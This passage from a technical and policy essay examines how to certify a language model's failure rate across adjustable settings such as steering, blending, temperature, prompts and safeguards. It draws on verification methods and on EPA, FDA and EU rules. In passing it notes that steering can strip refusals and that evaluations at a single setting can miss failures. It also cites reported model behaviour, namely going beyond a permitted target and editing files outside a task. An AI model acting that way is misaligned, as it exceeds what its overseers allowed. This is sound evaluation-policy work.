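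### Multiplying sensitivities layer by layer

Steering strength and mixture weight act earlier in the network, so their effects pass through many layers before reaching the token scores. The simplest way to bound these effects is to limit how much each layer can magnify a change (a Lipschitz bound) and multiply the limits together. If each of 24 layers can at most double a change, the combined bound is a magnification of nearly 17 million times.

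Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, has no overall Lipschitz bound in its usual form. This is a bigger obstacle than the softmax function, whose output changes by at most half as much as its input. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the softmax bound, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, derives the same constant from a limit on variance like the one in the temperature proof.

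Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the attention formula and constrained the weights throughout training so that the models would have a Lipschitz bound. Their largest models had 145 million parameters. One with a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

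That number is a worst case, far from how the network behaves in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the enormous bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model.

These bounds limit the effect of changing a network's input. Steering adds αv partway through the network, which changes the input to the later layers, so a small enough bound on those layers would help to give an L for α. Newhouse and colleagues explain that the effect of changing an early layer's weights also depends on how sensitive the later layers are. The same difficulty therefore applies to mixture weights.

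### Passing a whole range through the network

A verifier can calculate what the network might do over a whole range of settings at once, instead of looking for a single L. In interval bound propagation, it replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit, then works out the limits layer by layer up to the output.

The limits are always valid, but they widen quickly because the method does not track how numbers depend on one another. Let a = 1 + α and b = 1 − α, with α anywhere between 0 and 1. Then a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so the method gives limits of 1 and 3 for a + b, although the sum is always 2.

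CROWN, a more precise method, preserves many of these dependencies by expressing its limits as linear functions of the original input. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some of CROWN's intermediate limits with plain intervals to save memory. The final limits moved by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and by about 750 in a six-layer one. A verifier can tighten its limits by splitting the range and analysing each piece separately, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

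If the limits were tight enough, an evaluator could bound the failure rate at every setting in the range by testing a single random sample of requests. With the model running at T = 0, the verifier would try to prove, for each request, that the response is acceptable at every setting, and the evaluator would count any request without a proof as a failure. If 59 randomly drawn requests all got proofs, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that every setting in the range has a failure rate of at most 5%. This needs no correction for the number of settings, because a request that fails at even one setting already counts as a failure.

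*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) uses intervals to certify a range of weights within which a developer can update a model without losing its accuracy on an earlier task. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network once. When two models are blended linearly, each weight in the blend lies between the corresponding weights of the two models. Certifying the full range between each pair of weights would therefore cover every mixing proportion from 0 to 1.

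The limits have to hold for every network in that box, including a vast number that are not blends of the two. They also get looser as networks get deeper. In their experiments with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only a single linear layer, which classified hate speech or sentiment using numerical summaries of the text from a language model with fixed weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends CROWN to weights that lie in intervals, which could give tighter limits.

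Recent attempts to certify ranges of inputs for text models have also stayed small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million parameters. Even over a ball of radius 0.002 around the input, ordinary bounds were too wide to distinguish two of the model's attention heads, although a more structured description of the inputs could. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examined whether models that read text one token at a time would keep the same classifications when words were replaced with synonyms. In one set of tests on the Mamba architecture, the CROWN calculation failed in 39 of 40 cases, even though it is a tighter method in theory.

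### Proofs for rotated images

Work on image classifiers is the closest precedent for proving that a property holds at every value of a setting. The setting is the angle by which someone rotates the picture, and the claim to be proved is that the classifier labels the picture correctly at every angle in a range.

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), Batten, Zheng and colleagues sampled some rotation angles and fitted straight lines above and below each pixel's brightness as the angle changes. The lines are correct at the sampled angles but may be wrong between them. Because rotation has an exact formula, they could calculate how fast each pixel can change, bound the largest error between samples and move the lines outwards by that amount. They then used a verifier to check the classifier on every image that fits between the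 lines.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they certified 92.9% of images over a 30-degree range, compared with 87.8% for an earlier method, but had to split the range into ten 3-degree pieces. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they certified 66.0% of images for combined rotations of up to 2 degrees and slants of up to 2%, compared with 54.2% before. Most of that improvement came from using a stronger verifier.

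The classifiers had only a few layers. For a six-layer network and rotations of up to 15 degrees, the method certified just 2% of images within its time limit of 30 minutes per image when the range was not split.

Proofs of this kind have become faster and now cover larger networks. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes earlier exact verifiers as too slow to use during training and aims to make them fast enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for a larger CIFAR-100 image network by splitting its weights between two graphics processors, but the proof covers small changes to pixels, not rotation. For much larger image networks, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) instead searches for the worst transformation. The guarantee that this search converges relies on the network having a Lipschitz bound.

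This method's exact formula doesn't carry over to steering or blending. For a rotated image, the formula gives the change in the input, so the verifier only has to handle a small classifier. For a language model, the verifier would have to handle billions of weights and hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on those before it.

### Randomising the dial

A developer can also make the failure rate smooth by having the product add random noise to the deployer's chosen strength α each time it handles a request. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and R_σ(α) the resulting failure rate.

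Two nearby choices of α lead to heavily overlapping distributions of actual strengths, so their failure rates can't differ much, however abruptly the underlying model behaves. The slope of R_σ is at most 1/(σ√(2π)). A tighter form of the result, for a choice at distance d from a tested one, is

R_σ(α′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(R_σ(α)) + d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

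With σ = 0.25, certifying that R_σ is at most 2% at one choice also certifies that it is at most 5% at every choice up to 0.10 away. Certifying twenty choices therefore covers every choice from −2 to 2, with no assumption about the model. With a Bonferroni correction, this takes 5,940 responses if none fail, about as many as it took to certify 41 separate strengths.

But the guarantee applies only to the randomised product. When its other dials are in their dangerous positions, the four-dial assistant fails on 1% of requests at a fixed α of 1.4. Adding this noise would raise the rate to about 7.5%, because a third of the actual strengths would exceed 1.5.

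Noise can also hide a failure. If a developer randomised the mixture weight with σ = 0.2 around w = 0.45, a fifth of requests would fall inside the failing band, and the average failure rate would be 4.75%. The product would be within tolerance, but 20% of requests would fail if someone switched off the noise.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied the same theorem to all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, which appears to be the largest language model with a published guarantee over a range of weights. With noise of σ = 0.003 on every weight, the model's average safety score on a set of harmful requests was at least 0.9 out of 1. The theorem then gives a lower limit on the score of any other noisy version, depending on how far its weights have moved.

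This guarantee covers only a tiny distance. The guaranteed score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 once the model has moved a straight-line distance of 0.0038 in the space of all 7 billion weights. Changing every weight by one millionth would move the model more than twenty times as far. Randomising a single mixture weight instead of all the model's weights avoids this problem, because the guarantee then only has to cover changes in that one value.

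Chen and colleagues also found that the model usually tolerates much larger random changes. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions left its safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. In the worst direction, however, even a small change destroyed its abilities. Blending moves the weights in a particular direction, so tolerance of random changes doesn't guarantee a safe blend. In the earlier sweep, mixing in 10% of a base model cut a safety score by more than 25 points.

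The restriction to noisy products also arises outside language models. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) added noise to an image classifier's weights to prove that a hidden mark of ownership would survive small changes, but their proof holds only for the noisy version.

Certifying a single input in this way usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy runs, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). An evaluator who wants only the average failure rate needs one run per request, each with fresh noise.

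### Estimating the slope from tests

Without a proof, an evaluator can measure R at several settings and use the steepest slope between them as L, perhaps with a safety factor. But measured slopes give only a lower bound on L, because R may change faster somewhere else.

The steering experiment on Qwen3.5-27B shows how badly a bound estimated from the tested settings can fail. The rates of harmful responses at α = 1 and α = 5 give a slope of 0.08 percentage points per unit of α. An evaluator who multiplied this slope by ten to be safe would conclude that the rate stays below 1.8% between those settings, but at α = 2.5 it was above 37%. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives a reason to expect such peaks.

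More closely spaced tests make the estimate more believable, and an evaluator can try to refute it by measuring new pairs of neighbouring settings. The estimate is still an assumption, so the certificate should state it: "every setting in this range is within tolerance, provided that R changes by at most 10 points per unit of α".

A developer who controls the product can often avoid the problem by offering only tested settings. If the software rounds every requested strength to the nearest of 41 tested values, a certificate for those values covers every strength a deployer can select. Deployers lose little by being unable to choose an intermediate value such as α = 1.03. If the model's weights are open, however, anyone can remove the rounding.

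## What a certificate covers: rules for engines, medical devices and AI

A developer that offers only tested settings decides for itself what its certificate covers. If it also decides which other settings customers can realistically reach, it has a reason to leave out the ones most likely to fail. A regulator may therefore want a rule that determines which settings a certificate must cover. The US has such a rule for engines, because owners and mechanics can adjust many of them after sale, and an engine that is clean as shipped may pollute more once adjusted.

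### How the engine rule decides which settings count

In January 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a section on adjustable parameters to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Highway, Stationary, and Nonroad Programs* (2008). Manufacturers must follow it from model year 2027 and may do so earlier. Engines must meet the emission standards at every setting in what EPA calls the "practically adjustable range". This requirement applies to the worst case W, so low average emissions aren't enough. The section doesn't prescribe a grid of test settings, which leaves open how a manufacturer shows that an engine complies.

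A parameter that people adjust by hand, such as a screw, counts as practically adjustable if the adjustment is easy enough. The limits depend on the size of the engine:

| Engine power | Who adjusts it | Tools | Time | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | A typical user | Ordinary | 15 minutes | $30 |
| 30 to 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Ordinary | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | A qualified mechanic | Any available | 60 minutes | No limit |

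The costs are in 2020 dollars and exclude labour and tools. EPA also ignores adjustments that require extraordinary measures, such as removing the cylinder head or making a special tool. For engines of 30 to 560 kW, however, buying such a tool no longer counts as an extraordinary measure once it is sold online.

Separate rules apply to software. A programmable parameter is outside the range if the manufacturer protects it with a password or encryption and prevents the password from spreading. Otherwise, it is inside the range if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including devices that alter computer code. The range includes every operating mode that someone can select. If the manufacturer sells software that lets an independent mechanic reprogram the engine, the range also includes every setting reachable with that software. EPA treats all the programmable parameters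 that users can't select as one collective parameter, so a manufacturer can't clear them one at a time and ignore their combinations.

EPA makes two notable exceptions. It disregards a parameter if adjusting it can't affect emissions without making the engine run so badly that the operator would notice. For things that need refilling or recharging, such as diesel exhaust fluid or a hybrid battery, EPA can exclude parts of the range where the engine is unlikely to operate, so the engine doesn't have to meet the standards there.

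The manufacturer proposes the range, and EPA can check it later. Inspectors may buy engines and try to get past the limits. If they find that mechanics can adjust a parameter, EPA can require the manufacturer to include it for a later model year. A certificate doesn't cover any configuration that the manufacturer left out of its application.

Another EPA rule, reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows even a sealed parameter to be tested at any setting within the production tolerance around the nominal one, because no factory sets every engine identically. For a language model, the closest equivalent is the variation between software configurations and batch sizes.

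### What the same tests would mean for a language model

EPA wrote these tests for engines, so they apply to language models only by analogy, but the analogy is useful for identifying which adjustable settings a certificate would have to cover.

A hosted model runs on the developer's machines. If only the developer's staff can change its steering vector, the vector resembles an engine parameter behind a password. The certificate then needs to cover the vector only at the strength the developer uses, as long as nobody else gets access. It would also need to cover the different effort levels and system prompts, because customers can change these by following the documentation. It would not need to cover different temperatures on a service that ignores the customer's value.

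A contract would not have the same effect as a password. When Anthropic gave selected outsiders a steering tool in 2024, it barred them from using it in production. EPA assumes that operators are likely to make an adjustment if the manufacturer gives them specialised tools for it. By that reasoning, every steering strength the outsiders could select would count, even if they had agreed not to use the tool in production.

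A slider that users can move is the simplest case, since every position counts. If the slider on the web page stops at α = 1.5 but the server accepts requests with α = 2, the stop is inadequate and the range extends to 2. Rarely used settings would count too, because EPA's exclusion of unlikely operation applies only to things that need refilling or recharging. The four-dial assistant would therefore fail, however small the region of settings where it fails.

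The exception for noticeable damage would not take the dial out of the range. In the steering experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, the text at α = 5 was so incoherent that no deployer would keep that setting. But at α = 2.5, more than a third of the responses were both coherent and harmful, and a deployer could choose that strength without noticing anything wrong.

Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case. A regulator could set limits like those for engines, such as what a competent programmer can do in one day with $100 of rented computing. Changing the temperature takes seconds, a simple steering vector needs only about a hundred prompts, each run twice, and blending needs no training data. All three would probably fall within the limits. Because steering can remove a model's refusals, few capable open models would stay within a 5% tolerance at every setting.

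EPA can limit certification to the practically adjustable range partly because the law covers changes beyond that range by making it illegal for anyone to tamper with emission controls. The Code of Federal Regulations lists maximum civil penalties, at 2016 rates, of $44,539 per engine for a manufacturer or dealer and $4,454 for anyone else. Developers who release model weights usually want people to modify them, so a similar ban would defeat much of the purpose of the release.

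The engine analogy doesn't fit free-text system prompts well, because an engine can meet a standard at every setting but no useful model can meet one with every prompt. A rule for language models would have to require the developer to restrict prompts to an approved list or some other class.

### Approving changes before they happen

The engine rule covers a range of settings that exist when the product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices that use AI a way to get later changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain:

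- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

Suppose the developer of the four-dial assistant plans to add up to ten system prompts to the approved 20. The plan could name the kind of prompt, such as instructions for a new branch of the business, and fix the test in advance. If the other three dials stay at one setting, each new prompt needs 104 requests without a failure for 95% confidence in all ten. If deployers can also use the new prompts at all 125 grid positions of the other dials, the plan covers 1,250 new settings. Each setting then needs 198 requests without a failure, which makes 24,750 responses per prompt.

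The plan also has to specify what happens when a prompt fails the test. If the developer rewords the prompt and tries again, the new wording should use up another of the ten places, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

Such a plan suits changes the developer makes, like moving the default effort level from high to medium. Nobody runs a validation test each time a user moves a slider, so the plan doesn't suit sliders, and the developer has to include their positions in the original evaluation.

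The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and a deployer who makes such a change takes on the provider's obligations. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

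A provider that assessed a dial's whole range at the start would have a good argument that moving the dial within that range is a planned change. A deployer who found a way to turn it past that range could not make this argument. These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use training compute to determine when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. Steering, blending and system prompts use almost no training compute, so they would never reach the threshold, however much they change the model's behaviour.

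The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to fitting adjustable models. Developers that sign it agree to update their report on a model when its capabilities, tendencies or uses change enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. One example in the code is an increase in inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer. A developer that adds a higher effort level might therefore have to update its report even if the weights stay the same.

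Avionics engineers separate a program from the file of values that configures it for a particular aircraft. The software standard DO-178C lets them verify the two separately if they have shown that the program works correctly with every file that follows the defined structure and limits, and can handle files that don't. They then check that each file contains the right values. A language model's configuration file is also easy to check, since software can reject a temperature of 3 or a prompt that isn't on an approved list. But showing that the model behaves acceptably with every permitted file is as hard as certifying every setting.

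### The settings that developers report

AI developers have no rule like EPA's specifying which settings to evaluate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports tests done before their September 2026 release, shows how much the choice of settings can matter. The two products have identical weights, but Fable, which is available to everyone, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can use Mythos with looser safeguards.

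Anthropic tested how often its models responded harmlessly to harmful requests in seven languages, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the system prompt of its consumer product, Claude.ai:

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

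Fable 5.1's failure rate was 5.33% through the API, more than eleven times its 0.47% rate on Claude.ai. It had the worst score through the API and practically tied for the best on Claude.ai. With a 5% tolerance, the measured rate would be too high through the API but acceptable on Claude.ai, although the API figure's margin of error of 0.73 points extends below 5%. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail. With the Claude.ai prompt, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

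Neither column applies directly to a company that builds a product on the API and writes its own system prompt. The product's failure rate may not lie between the two, since the company's prompt could make the model less careful than it is with no prompt. Anthropic also ran these tests without some of its production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

For models that let users turn reasoning on or off, Anthropic combines the results from both modes, which could hide a difference between the modes. This doesn't affect the results for Fable 5.1, because it always reasons.

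Anthropic ran most of its capability tests at maximum effort with default temperature and top-p. High effort makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but it doesn't always give the highest score. On FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher levels it solved more of the problems but scored lower, because it also made more small changes to files outside the task, which the benchmark counts as failures.

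Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 varied more settings. The investigating model could change the system prompt, the tools and the effort level, and it ran about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios. The published scores are averages over all the investigations, so they don't show failure rates at particular settings. Anthropic acknowledges that full coverage is impossible and lists gaps, including languages other than English and very long tasks.

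Independent evaluators also have to choose settings. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a temperature of 1, default top-p and top-k, and maximum effort. Listing the settings is good practice because another evaluator can then repeat the test or see how a product's settings differ from those tested.

### Safeguards are settings too

A safeguard that the developer can switch on or off changes the failure rate just as a dial does. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, and they scored 60.9% and 55.8% respectively on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also treats the more permissive safeguards on Mythos as the only difference between the two models.

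More safeguards don't always give better results. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag some requests, an older model answers them instead. In Anthropic's audit, the product scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The older models' answers may also have been less capable of causing harm, but the alignment score doesn't measure that.

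This kind of substitution caused trouble for outside evaluators of the earlier Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled the fallback. Evaluators' scores also describe different things, because some tried to measure Fable 5 alone and others measured the product with its refusals and substitutions, both of which are reasonable.

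SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the best recent argument for testing several safeguard states. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested variants of one OpenAI model with full production safeguards, with only the separate biological classifiers switched off, and with no biological safeguards. On a benchmark of requests for help in evading screening, every variant with production safeguards refused. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused, so the model's own training was contributing little to the protection.

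SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the benchmark. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If SecureBio had tested only the production setting, it would have found no failures and missed a weakness that would have mattered as soon as an attacker got past the classifiers.

Comparisons between models also depend on which safeguards were active. On a test of whether a model facing a difficult task goes beyond its permitted target, OpenAI reported a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference reflects an improvement in the model itself only if GPT-6 Astra also ran without those safeguards.

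### What prompts a new evaluation

Developers mostly publish new safety evaluations when they release a new or updated model. OpenAI, for example, published four rounds of results in 11 weeks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) then covered an October update to two existing models, and an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

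This schedule catches changes the developer makes to the weights, but not a deployer rewriting a system prompt or lowering the effort level, since neither creates a new model. In a correction to the Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI was writing about how well good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the caution applies equally to controls such as the system prompt and effort level.

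Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes a related distinction. It argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low, but lists as a limitation that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A failure that occurs only at a particular combination of dial positions belongs in the second group.

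Safeguards can change faster than models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June, and by 11 June it had changed one of the safeguards and revised the card. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, the original safeguard limited the model's help with developing advanced language models by changing prompts, applying steering vectors or using a light form of fine-tuning. It affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic and did not notify the user.

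In that design the provider changes the model's settings during use. A customer evaluating the model could not have known whether a particular answer came from the ordinary setting or a steered one. At the average rate, the safeguard would affect about three of 10,000 varied requests, but an evaluation focused on language-model research could trigger it far more often. A certificate for such a product has to cover the rule for changing the settings, and the evaluator needs to know when that rule takes effect.

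### Capping, locking and logging

A developer can reduce testing by offering fewer settings. Certifying the four-dial assistant's whole grid takes 527,500 responses if none fail. If the developer fixes the steering strength and the temperature, the five mixture weights and 20 prompts give only 100 settings. Each setting then needs 149 responses without a failure, or 14,900 in total, about a thirty-fifth as many as the whole grid.

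Capping a dial usually saves less testing. Limiting α to 1.5 removes the assistant's failing region but only one of the five grid positions for α, so certifying the remaining 2,000 settings still takes 414,000 responses. To choose the cap, the developer also has to find the failing region first or have some other reason to distrust high strengths. As with the slider, the server has to enforce either restriction.

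Locks let a developer restrict a setting to certain customers. Anthropic does this with Mythos, which organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply to use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also planned to limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first. The public certificate doesn't have to cover locked settings, but the customers who can use them need separate test results. Checking who those customers are reduces the risk of deliberate misuse, but not the risk that a setting makes the model fail by accident.

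Logs show how much of a product's use the certificate covers, though they don't prevent anything. Suppose a certificate limits the failure rate to 5% at every listed setting, and the logs show that 2% of requests used other settings. Even if all of those requests failed, the overall failure rate would be at most 6.9%. Without logs, the evaluator can't calculate this limit. A developer that discovers a bad setting can also use the logs to find and warn the deployers who used it.

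For this, a log has to record the value of every dial, the model version, the safeguards in force and any switch to another model. System prompts may contain confidential business information, so the developer can record a hash of each prompt instead, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash is enough to check whether the prompt is on the approved list.

All these restrictions have drawbacks for users. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* refers developers to a section on adjusting effort if easy requests take too long, and a developer who couldn't adjust it would have to accept the delay or use another model. Locks also stop legitimate work. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, so it expects them to keep blocking some harmless requests. Researchers who study how steering works need the steering strengths that a cautious developer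 would remove.

Restricting a control is most justified when few people use it and it multiplies the number of settings to test. Steering strength in a customer-service product may well be such a control, particularly if prompting achieves the same effect. Effort levels, by contrast, are few and save users time and money, so testing every level is better than restricting them.

None of these measures is reliable once the weights are public. Anyone can delete a cap, no password protects the activations, and the developer receives no logs. A certificate can still cover one exact configuration, identified by a hash of the weights, the software version, the system prompt and the value of every other dial. A deployer who uses that configuration unchanged can rely on the result for the kinds of request the evaluator tested.

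A developer might be able to build a stop into the weights themselves. EPA accepts a physical stop if forcing it would cause damage that would take too much time or money to repair. Jang and colleagues applied a similar principle to image-recognition adapters, which they trained to collapse when someone rescales them. A determined user might repair these adapters with further training, so an evaluator would have to measure how much time and computing the repair takes before counting such a stop as a limit on the range.
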